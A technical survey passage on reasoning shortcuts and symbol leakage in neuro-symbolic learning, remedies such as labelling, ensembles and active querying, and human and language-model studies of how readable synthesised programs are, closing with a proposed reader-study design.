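A symbol can have the right label and still carry information that doesn't belong to it, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the red-light symbol is a number between 0 and 1. The network outputs 1 for a red light alone, 0.9 for a red light with a pedestrian in front of it, and 0 when there is no red light. Every value rounds to the right answer. But a learned program could sound the horn when the value is between 0.85 and 0.95. A reader would see a condition on red lights and couldn't tell from the code that it detects pedestrians.

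A builder can test for this by rounding every symbol to its nearest permitted value and running the program again. If accuracy falls, the program was using information that the symbols' names don't convey. The test is easy for a system like ROAP, whose symbols are unrounded numbers that should take one of ten values. The test detects only information hidden in the fractions, and would not reveal a network that outputs the wrong permitted value.

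A symbol may also depend on the wrong part of the image. A pedestrian symbol, for example, should respond to the pedestrian and not to the zebra crossing underneath. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* cites a finding by Raman and colleagues that training does not reliably produce symbols that respond only to the relevant part of the image. A simple test would be to cover parts of the image and check whether the symbol changes.

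### When the program is learned too

A hand-written program at least fixes the role each symbol should play. When the system learns the program as well, the symbols and the program can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*. For a small version of the parity task, they counted 64 shortcuts when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 when the model had to learn it.

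In one example, the training data contain pairs of digits in which both are odd, both are even, or the first is odd and the second even. The model has to output 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. A network can reduce each digit to 1 for odd and 0 for even, and the program can subtract the second symbol from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, an order that never occurs in training.

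Bortolotti and colleagues define what counts as correct in order to say when a model avoids such shortcuts. Learned symbols have no names, so the definition allows any reordering of the symbols and any reversible change to the values of each, as long as the program undoes the change. They then prove an *identifiability* theorem, which states when the data leave only one possible solution. If a task has no joint shortcuts of the consistent kind, any model that fits the data perfectly has the correct symbols and the correct program, apart from the changes allowed above.

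The theorem assumes that each input determines its symbols, that the symbols determine the output, and that the model can't improve its fit by spreading probability over several symbols. The last assumption rules out one way leakage can happen. The theorem is also about symbols that take a limited set of values, so it doesn't directly cover ROAP's unrounded numbers.

Even when all of this holds, the reader still has to work out what each symbol stands for. For example, the backwards digit reader counts as correct under this definition when the task is to find the gap between two digits.

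In their experiments, the theorem's condition separated success from failure quite well. The table compares DeepProbLog, which received the rule, with Deep Symbolic Learning, which had to learn it. Before scoring the symbols, the researchers matched them to the true ones as well as possible. The last column gives the score of the learned program when run on the true symbols.

| Task | Rule | Outputs | Symbols | Learned program |
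|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Addition | Learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity | Learned | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

On addition, which has no joint shortcuts, the system recovered both the digits and the rule. On parity, it recovered neither, although its outputs were mostly right. A measure of how many symbols the network had merged was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value we would expect if it used only two of the ten digit labels, one for odd digits and one for even.

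### Whether short programs favour the right symbols

Bortolotti and colleagues did not penalise program length, but their models still tended to learn simpler rules and fewer symbols. A length penalty would also favour this on these tasks. With the true digits, the parity program is `(s1 + s2) mod 2`, which has length 5 if every variable, constant and operator counts as one. With the merged symbols and the incomplete training data, `t1 - t2` is enough, which has length 3. In the driving example, the correct program is `pedestrian or red_light`, of length 3. If the network merges the two symbols into one, the program is `t`, of length 1.

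In other cases the penalty helps. Suppose a network reads every digit *n* as 9 − *n* and the task is addition. The program then has to be `18 - (t1 + t2)`, which is longer than `s1 + s2`, so the penalty favours the correct reading. Undoing a thorough scrambling of the digits would take a much longer program. In general, a length penalty discourages wrong symbols that the program has to correct, and encourages wrong symbols that already include part of the computation. It can discourage or encourage doubled symbols, depending on the tasks.

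If the network processes each object separately and many tasks share its symbols, it can do little of the program's computation. A length penalty is then more likely to remove wrong symbols than to favour them. ROAP meets both conditions, and the one failing run that the penalty largely fixed is consistent with this argument, but a single run is weak evidence.

A merged symbol can mislead readers if it is given the name the designer had hoped for, but it doesn't have to. If the builder calls the driving symbol "reason to stop" instead of "red light", the one-symbol program accurately describes what the model does. It is less informative than the original rule and couldn't be reused in the ambulance, but a reader would know that. Marconato and colleagues describe a method for agents learning by trial and error that deliberately reduces both the number of symbols and the size of the learned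 rules.

### Labelling the symbols

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols and train the network on those labels. This fixes the symbols but not necessarily the program. Bortolotti and colleagues tested it on the incomplete parity data, using a model that learns both the symbols and the program. In some versions, they also trained the program separately on the true symbols and correct outputs.

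| Training given | Pairs like those in training | Even digit first, odd digit second |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Program training | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for all symbols | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With all the symbols labelled, the model still got most of the unfamiliar pairs wrong, because no training example showed what the program should do with them. Only the combination worked, and even then the learned program scored just 0.69 on the unfamiliar pairs when run on the true symbols, with large differences between runs.

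The number of labels needed depends on how the network processes its input. Marconato and colleagues point out that one that processes the whole input at once may need labels for every combination of symbols, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. If the network processes objects separately, a label for one digit helps wherever that digit appears. Another way to reduce the number of labels is to label a few examples of each symbol and train the network to place new inputs near the examples they resemble. This works only if inputs with the same symbol form clear clusters.

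Some methods include labels without appearing to. Takemura and Inoue (2026, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*) study a task with four training sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three ways of labelling the digits fit these sums, including one in which 2 is read as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. They report that their way of connecting the network's outputs to the rules greatly reduces shortcuts. But in the rules they print, a sum of 5 is accepted only if the first picture is a 2 and the second a 3. This in effect labels both pictures, which is possible only because each sum in the training data comes from only one pair of digits.

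Labels are also useful when there are too few to train on. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen outputs for a symbol and finds no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided future inputs resemble the ones checked. If the symbols have no names, the builder must first match each one to a meaning, using examples that aren't in the check. Tang and Ellis, among others, match symbols this way after training. Marconato and colleagues warn that matching fails when the network has merged symbols, because renaming can't separate them.

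### Remedies without labels

Several methods that need fewer resources are meant to stop the network from merging symbols. One trains a second network to reconstruct the picture from its symbols, which is difficult if a 3 and a 5 share a symbol. Another rewards the network for using all the available symbols about equally often. *Contrastive learning* trains the network to give slightly altered copies of a picture the same symbol and to give other pictures different symbols.

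Bortolotti and colleagues tried all three on the parity task, separately and together, and found no improvement in the accuracy of the symbols or the program. Contrastive learning did reduce merging, but that may not be enough. In the small addition problem, forbidding two digits from sharing a number cuts the relabellings from 16 to 8, and seven of those eight are still wrong.

Adding tasks that treat the symbols differently can remove the rest, but it requires collecting outputs for each task. Marconato and colleagues list how to design such sets of tasks as an open problem.

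When the shortcuts can't be removed, knowing which symbols they affect is still useful. A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks, typically five to ten, and encourages each to find a different solution that fits the data. In the driving example, some networks will read pedestrians as red lights and others will do the reverse, but all of them will agree about green lights, because the rule determines what that symbol must mean. Disagreement therefore marks the symbols a reader shouldn't trust. The builder needs no labels to find them, but must train several networks instead of one. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

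### Asking the user

A system can need fewer labels if it asks only for the most informative ones. In the addition problem with eight relabellings, Takemura and colleagues need two questions. A label for the picture of 0 leaves two relabellings, and a label for the picture of 1 settles which is correct. Their method asks about the picture that has the largest number of different readings among the remaining relabellings. Its guarantee requires a complete list of relabellings, which may be impossible to produce for a large task. An ensemble of networks gives a rougher guide. Marconato and colleagues report that asking about the symbols on which the networks disagree reduces the number of labels needed.

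*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* applies questioning to systems that learn the program but use pre-trained networks. These networks already have named symbols, so the problem is that they sometimes misread an input. In the paper's example, a user wants to count the entries above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. The entries are a 3, a digit that could be 0 or 8, a digit that could be 6 or 9, and a 7. The user gives the correct answer, 2. If the network reads the second entry as 8, the correct program returns 3, so an ordinary synthesiser rejects it.

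For each picture, the paper's tool, SmartLabel, keeps a set of plausible readings that is very likely to include the true one. In the example, the correct program now returns "2 or 3", so it is kept, but so are three wrong programs. SmartLabel then chooses the question that will eliminate the most programs in the worst case. Asking about the second entry eliminates one program if the answer is 0 and two if it is 8, whereas asking about the third might eliminate none. SmartLabel keeps asking questions this way until all the remaining programs behave alike.

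In 112 tasks covering image editing, arithmetic on handwritten digits and image search, it found the intended program 98% of the time, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods, which treated the network's readings as correct, managed at most 65%. A handful of questions can therefore be enough when the symbols already have names, but we don't know from this result how many a jointly trained system would need.

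### Pre-trained models for perception

Prompting a large pre-trained model for the symbols avoids the main cause of reasoning shortcuts. The model was trained without the program, so it cannot have learned labels that happen to suit that program. The model can still be wrong about what is in the image.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* compared the best prompted model with the best specially trained network on five tasks, using the same kind of program for both. Prompting was ahead by 39 percentage points on family relationships and by 15 on questions about simple objects. Training was ahead by 31 points on leaves, 25 on handwritten formulas and 11 on sums of five digits. The prompted models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably narrow or close the gaps.

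The trained network's 31-point lead on leaves is a poor reason to prefer it when the program has to serve as an explanation, because many of the answers behind that lead relied on labels that people rejected. The prompted model's errors were easier to trace. When it called an elliptical leaf oblong, the tree gave the wrong species, and anyone who compared the label with the photograph could see why. The trained network was also more sensitive to noise. It lost 11 points of accuracy when 3% random noise was added to the leaf photographs, while the prompted model lost 6.

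Marconato and colleagues are more cautious about pre-trained models. They cite studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, and consider it an open question whether the models have learned shortcuts of their own. A prompted model's wrong labels also have familiar English names, so a reader may be less inclined to check them than ROAP's unnamed symbols.

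## Testing whether people can read the code

A program explains nothing to people who can't follow it, even when its symbols are correct and the code is exactly what runs. Tang and Ellis inferred that ROAP's shorter programs were easier to interpret, but they didn't test any readers. *Programmatic policies* are programs that choose the actions of a robot or a game player. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) report that researchers in this area likewise commonly print a few programs and state that they are interpretable. They attribute this mainly to the cost of a proper study, which needs people who can program.

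Some researchers have tested readers' understanding, mostly of logic programs, decision rules and formulas. These differ from programs that compute with symbols produced by a neural network, but following them takes much the same work.

### Ways of measuring readability

The most common test gives people the code and some new inputs and asks for the outputs. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used three versions of this test. In *simulation*, people work out the output themselves. In *verification*, they check an output that someone else proposes. In a *counterfactual* question, one input changes and they say whether a given output would still be correct. Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation, and people got more of them wrong. Testing only simulation may therefore overestimate how well readers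 know what the output depends on.

People can also trace code line by line and get the right output without knowing what the program is for. A researcher can detect this by asking them to explain or name the program. Someone then has to grade the answers, preferably by rules set beforehand.

Asking people to find or repair an error is the test closest to how builders want to use readable code. It is also the hardest to interpret, because people who can run the program may repair it by trial and error without understanding it.

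Response time is easy to record but can't be used alone, since a fast answer may be a guess. Lage and colleagues counted times only for correct answers and told people to put accuracy before speed. Harder explanations slowed people down but didn't clearly make them less accurate, so accuracy alone would not have clearly separated easy explanations from hard ones.

The last measure is stated preference, where people rate a program or choose between two. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, explain why this measure can give different results from the others. They distinguish *comprehensibility*, how accurately people can apply a model to new cases, from *plausibility*, how willing they are to accept it as an explanation. Anyone can apply the rule that tomorrow's temperature will be about the same as today's, but few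 people would accept it as an explanation of a weather forecast. A long and detailed rule may convince people who couldn't apply it. Lage and colleagues cite a study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the software too much.

In Lage and colleagues' own experiments, participants' ratings mostly agreed with their speed. This agreement is weaker support for ratings than it seems, because the participants were online workers who earned more per hour by finishing quickly, which gave them a reason to like whatever they could do fast.

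### Students reading logic programs

In the 1980s, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning. People who study what a system learned must then do better at the task than people who study only the data. A group that included Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid tested programs in the logic language Prolog against this standard in two experiments at the University of Osnabrück.

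In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course each read four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each program called its relation `p`, so the students had to work out what it meant. They answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the relation held between two particular people. The researchers varied whether the programs used the names `mother` and `father` or the meaningless `q1` and `q2`, and whether they included a helper relation, `p1`, which meant "parent".

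Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. The helper relation did not generally do so, even though it can make code much shorter. A program that defines great-grandparent using only mother and father needs eight rules, one for each combination of three parents, but with the helper it needs three. The helper improved scores on that program only when the names were meaningless and the students had not yet tried to name the relation. The gain was about 1.6 questions out of seven, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

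Students who could name a relation correctly also answered more questions about it, but asking them to think of a name first did not improve their answers. Good readers are probably better at both tasks. Slower students tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.38, so time accounted for only about 14% of the variation in scores.

Readability also depended on the reader. In a pilot study, 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well found the same material easy. Most named every relation correctly, whether or not the names inside the program were meaningful.

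The second experiment, with 43 students, came closer to Michie's standard. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a rule of made-up chemistry and gave 22 of the students positive and negative examples. Only one found the rule. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of seven on the questions. Their average rose to 5.24 after they read four rules that the learning system Metagol had produced from the same examples.

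Practice can't explain most of that improvement, because a separate group of 21 students who read the rules straight away averaged 4.33. But the starting score makes the improvement look larger than it was. If five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, as in the first experiment, guessing would give 2.5 on average, so many students had probably answered "don't know". With the rules in front of them, both groups still did much better than guessing. This is good evidence that people who know the language can apply a short machine-learned program they could not have found themselves.

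### When an explanation makes people worse

Some of the same researchers then looked for harmful explanations. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Nine territories lie on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. They disguised the game because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, probably in part because adults already played it well.

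Ai and colleagues showed their participants short texts and pictures instead of code. These were based on a logic program for winning a game, which a learning system had found. The program depends on the idea of a pair, which means that a player has two of the three territories needed to win and the third is still free.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied some worked examples, and then chose moves in 15 equivalent positions. Half saw the explanations with the examples. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, all with middling scores at the start.

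| Position | Rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | None found |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better than without it (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, then reach a winning two-move position after the opponent blocks it | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, because only the harm is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Testing three kinds of position gives three chances of a lucky result, so the usual correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017.

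Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". An explanation has to be small enough for people to take in, or they learn part of a rule and apply it wrongly. It also has to save them work. The one-move rule saves none, because following it is the same as looking for a winning move. The two-move rule saves work because counting pairs is quicker than imagining every reply.

Ai and colleagues estimated from the strategies people wrote down afterwards that the online group could take in about two clauses of a logic program and a group of students about four. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full. But the estimates come from the same experiment that the window is supposed to explain, so these numbers are rough guides at best.

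The written answers also show that people can be much worse at explaining a strategy than at using it. Among online participants asked about two-move positions, 2 of the 37 answers from people who had seen explanations were good descriptions of the strategy, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. A difference of one answer is too small to be evidence of an improvement, although Ai and colleagues count it as one. The students gave better descriptions, with 9 good answers out of 23 after explanations and 1 out of 9 without.

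Showing people a program may therefore be worse than not showing it. Breaking the material up may help. In a later study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. This suggests teaching readers a program's simplest learned functions before showing them the code that calls those functions.

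### People repairing synthesised programs

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested readers on programs written by their synthesiser, LEAPS. The programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The code has loops and conditions, and uses readable commands such as `move` and `turnLeft`.

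The researchers took programs that performed imperfectly on three tasks and asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve them. With three edits, the average reward rose by 97.1%, and with five it rose by 125%.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. The paper's acknowledgements list three participants, so probably only three people took part. The programs they edited must also have been worse than those LEAPS usually produces. Over five training runs, LEAPS averaged rewards of 0.81, 0.45 and 0.45 on the three tasks, where the maximum is 1. Raising those scores to 1 would improve them by 89% on average, which is less than the improvement the participants achieved.

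The results show that people could improve the programs by editing them, but not how much of the improvement came from reading the code. Trivedi and colleagues report no comparison with people who could run the program but not see its code, or with a computer trying small edits at random. A program with a reward near zero may have many edits that improve it, so random edits might also have helped.

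### Language models as readers

Bashir and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of human readers with an automated score called LINT. One copy of a language model, GPT-4 in their experiments, reads a program and explains it in plain English. A second copy receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. The score measures how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's.

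The instructions for the explanation forbid line-by-line description and programming jargon. Otherwise, a model could restate the code in English, even describing a neural network weight by weight, and the second model could rebuild it. A third copy of the model checks the explanation for jargon. The second model makes five attempts to rebuild the code, and LINT keeps the best.

Bashir and colleagues had no human scores to compare with, so they tested LINT on programs they had deliberately made harder to read. They began with ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as computing factorials, and ten entries from a contest for unreadable code that solved the same problems. LINT gave every ordinary program a perfect score and every contest entry zero. This is an easy test, because "it computes factorials" is almost a complete explanation of the factorial program.

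A harder test used 20 synthesised programs that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. Bashir and colleagues added lines that did not affect a program's behaviour. The table gives the share of game situations in which the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original, and the share of opponents against which it got the same result. For comparison, the last row gives these figures for another of the 20 programs, chosen at random, in place of the rebuilt one.

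| Program | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| As synthesised | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| With 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| With 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| A different program from the set | 0.733 | 0.615 |

With 23 useless lines (the last row), the rebuilt program scored 0.73, the same as the average for a program chosen at random from the set. Without that baseline, 0.73 could look like a good score. GPT-4's explanation had lost whatever distinguished the original program from the others. Ten programs written by people, which Bashir and colleagues padded with 38 and then 71 lines, showed the same trend but a smaller fall, from 0.98 to 0.85 on actions.

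A high score doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. In one of the printed examples, the original program gives training workers the highest priority by putting that instruction in an inner loop. GPT-4's explanation omits the priority, and the rebuilt program has no inner loop. The two programs still behave identically, because at the start of the game the player can't yet afford or produce anything else. Someone who relied on that explanation could wrongly predict what the original program would do with different starting resources.

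Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of the subject than the intended readers, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language. They say that human studies should remain the standard, and that LINT should not become a training objective, since a system could then learn to produce explanations that convey the code in ways the rules don't catch. Scores are comparable only if the same model produced them. A current model would probably be unaffected by useless lines that hindered GPT-4 in 2023, and would then give a high score to code that still confuses people.

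### Whether shorter code is easier to read

The MicroRTS experiment supports using a length penalty to remove dead code, though its only reader was a language model. It provides less evidence about code in which every line affects what the program does. In the Osnabrück experiment, ancestor was the hardest of the four relations, and fewer than half of the students could name it. Its definition is short but recursive, meaning that it refers to itself, so readers have to follow it through several rounds.

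Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure how much length matters compared with other features. They generated 1,000 mathematical formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Some questions asked for a formula's approximate value, and others asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stays within bounds as *x* changes. They received 2,672 answers from 334 people, many of them from university departments. For each type of formula they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, and then fitted this equation:

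readability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2*L* − 0.5*P* − 3.4*F* − 4.5*N*

*L* is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, and *P* is the number of operations. *F* is the number of operations that aren't basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and *N* is the number of times one of these operations is applied directly to another.

Length has the smallest weight, but the weights can't be interpreted separately, because adding anything to a formula changes several of the counts. Adding another variable to a sum also adds an operator, which lowers the score by 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.9 points. Taking the sine of an expression lowers it by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the expression is itself a cosine. If sin(cos *x*) counts as one nesting, it scores 66.2, almost the same as a sum of 15 variables, which scores 66.3 despite being nearly ten times as long.

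ROAP's language has only basic arithmetic, so a formula's score under this equation depends only on its length. The length penalty cut the average program length from 21.6 to 9.6. If those lengths count operators and variables, the penalty removed about six of each, and the equation predicts that the score would rise by only about 5 points.

The equation is rough. Virgolin and colleagues fitted it to 73 data points, and it explained about half of the variation in answers. The respondents were unusually comfortable with mathematics, and none of the formulas had loops, conditions or named steps. Still, the equation shows that ranking formulas by length alone can put them in the wrong order.

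Virgolin and colleagues then used the equation in place of length in a search for formulas that fit data. On most of their 13 datasets, this search found more accurate formulas than one that minimised length. On one industrial dataset, its more accurate formulas typically had 9 symbols and a training error of 0.29, compared with 6 symbols and 0.37 for the search that minimised length. The 9-symbol formulas used fewer functions such as sines and logarithms. The researchers judged them easier to interpret by inspecting them, but did not check this judgement with the public.

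Lage and colleagues tested rules instead of formulas, with 150 people in each of six experiments. Each question listed rules for an alien's food preferences or symptoms, such as "rainy and grumpy → dairy or vegetables". The aliens were imaginary so that nobody could use outside knowledge. The researchers removed people who failed the practice questions and a few who had probably been distracted, which left 367 of the 900.

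| Change to the rules | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining the concepts by name instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

The effect of repetition could be due to chance, and the effects of length were statistically clear only for medicine. (The paper's text says only for food, but its results table shows medicine.) New concepts slowed people down far more than new lines did.

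In the fourth row, people were slower when a recurring condition was named and defined at the top than when the rules repeated it in full. This is some evidence against naming parts of code to make it more readable. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite result, and suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The result may not carry over to code that people read often. Each question had a new alien with new rules, so readers had to learn new names each time and had little chance to use them, whereas someone who learns a library function may see it many times.

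Shorter rules aren't always easier to use, and people don't always prefer them either. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked 390 people to judge the plausibility of rules that a computer had learned from data, and collected nearly 3,000 judgements. They found no evidence of a preference for shorter rules in any of the four subject areas, and in two of them people preferred longer ones.

One of their explanations is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed description as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. "It will rain and the river will flood" can't be more likely than "it will rain", but the added detail makes it sound more convincing. An extra condition can likewise make a rule more persuasive without making it more accurate or easier to apply, so using user ratings to decide program length could produce needlessly long code.

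Software engineers have looked for a formula that predicts how hard ordinary code is to understand. Bashir and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Simone Scalabrino and others that found no existing measure does this well. Length is therefore one weak predictor among several.

### What a length count misses

Suppose a network reads photographs of a clock and outputs the hour *h*, from 0 to 11, and the minute *m*. The program has to return the angle between the two hands. Here is a short version:

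```
d = abs(30*h - 5.5*m)
return min(d, 360 - d)
```

And here is one with named intermediate steps:

```
minute_hand = 6*m
hour_hand = 30*h + 0.5*m
gap = abs(hour_hand - minute_hand)
return min(gap, 360 - gap)
```

The two programs are equivalent, because 0.5*m* − 6*m* is −5.5*m*. At half past three, both return 75 degrees. If each number, variable, operator and function name counts as one token, the first has 14 tokens and the second has 22, so a length penalty would select the first.

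A reader who only wants the answer for a given time would probably be faster with the first program too, because it has less arithmetic. But someone checking whether the program is right can compare each number in the second program with a real clock. The minute hand turns 6 degrees a minute, and the hour hand turns 30 degrees an hour, or half a degree a minute. Nothing on a clock face turns 5.5 degrees a minute, so a reader of the first program has to work out where that number comes from.

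Suppose training had produced a faulty program that leaves out the hour hand's movement between hours. In the short version, 5.5 becomes 6, and the faulty line, `abs(30*h - 6*m)`, looks more convincing than the correct one because 30 and 6 are both familiar from clocks. In the longer version, the fault appears as `hour_hand = 30*h`, and anyone who thinks about the hour hand at half past three can see that something is missing.

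Much of this advantage comes from the descriptive names. If `minute_hand`, `hour_hand` and `gap` became `v1`, `v2` and `v3`, the program would still have 22 tokens but would be harder to check. A synthesiser that writes such steps without descriptive names would lose much of the benefit.

### A test that a builder could run

The studies above suggest a design that a small team could complete in a few weeks.

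1. **Choose the programs at random** from everything the system produced, including the long ones. Hand-picked listings show how readable the best programs are, not the typical ones.
2. **Prepare several versions of each program.** Useful ones are the code as synthesised, the same code after simplification, and the simplified code with named steps. A further group should get only input-output examples. Without that group, the team can't tell whether the code helps, does nothing or does harm.
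3. **Recruit people like the eventual users** and teach them the programming language. Give everyone practice questions and decide beforehand what score counts as ready. Anyone recruiting online should expect to lose a large share, as Lage and colleagues did.
4. **Give readers the correct symbols as text.** If they see photographs instead, a wrong answer could come from the picture and not the code.
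5. **Ask for outputs on new inputs,** and include some counterfactual questions. Choose inputs for which a likely misreading gives a different answer. For the clock, three o'clock is a bad question because the faulty program also returns 90 degrees. At half past three it returns 90 when the right answer is 75.
6. **Ask what the program does, in a sentence or two.** Two people should grade the answers by a written scheme, without knowing which version each reader saw.
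7. **Plant a fault and ask readers to repair it.** Limit how often they can run the program, and give another group the same number of runs and edits with the operations in the code disguised. The difference between the groups shows how much reading contributed.
8. **Record the time for every answer, and ask for ratings last.** Pay a flat fee for the session, with a bonus for accuracy, so that people don't prefer a version simply because it lets them finish sooner.

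Each person should see only one version of any program, since the first version would give away the answers to the next. The order of the programs should also vary from person to person, because readers get faster with practice.

The number of people needed depends on how small a difference matters. In the second Osnabrück experiment, scores out of seven had a standard deviation of about 2.2. With that much variation, a team needs about 19 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two questions, and about 76 per group for a difference of one. Before collecting data, the team should write down the smallest difference it cares about and the score at which it will call the programs readable.

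A language-model score like LINT can extend the test to programs that no person has time to read. The team would first score the programs from the human study and check whether the score ranks them as the readers did. If it does, the team can use it to screen the remaining programs, always comparing their scores with that of a randomly chosen program from the same system. The team needs to repeat the check whenever it changes the language model or the programming language.
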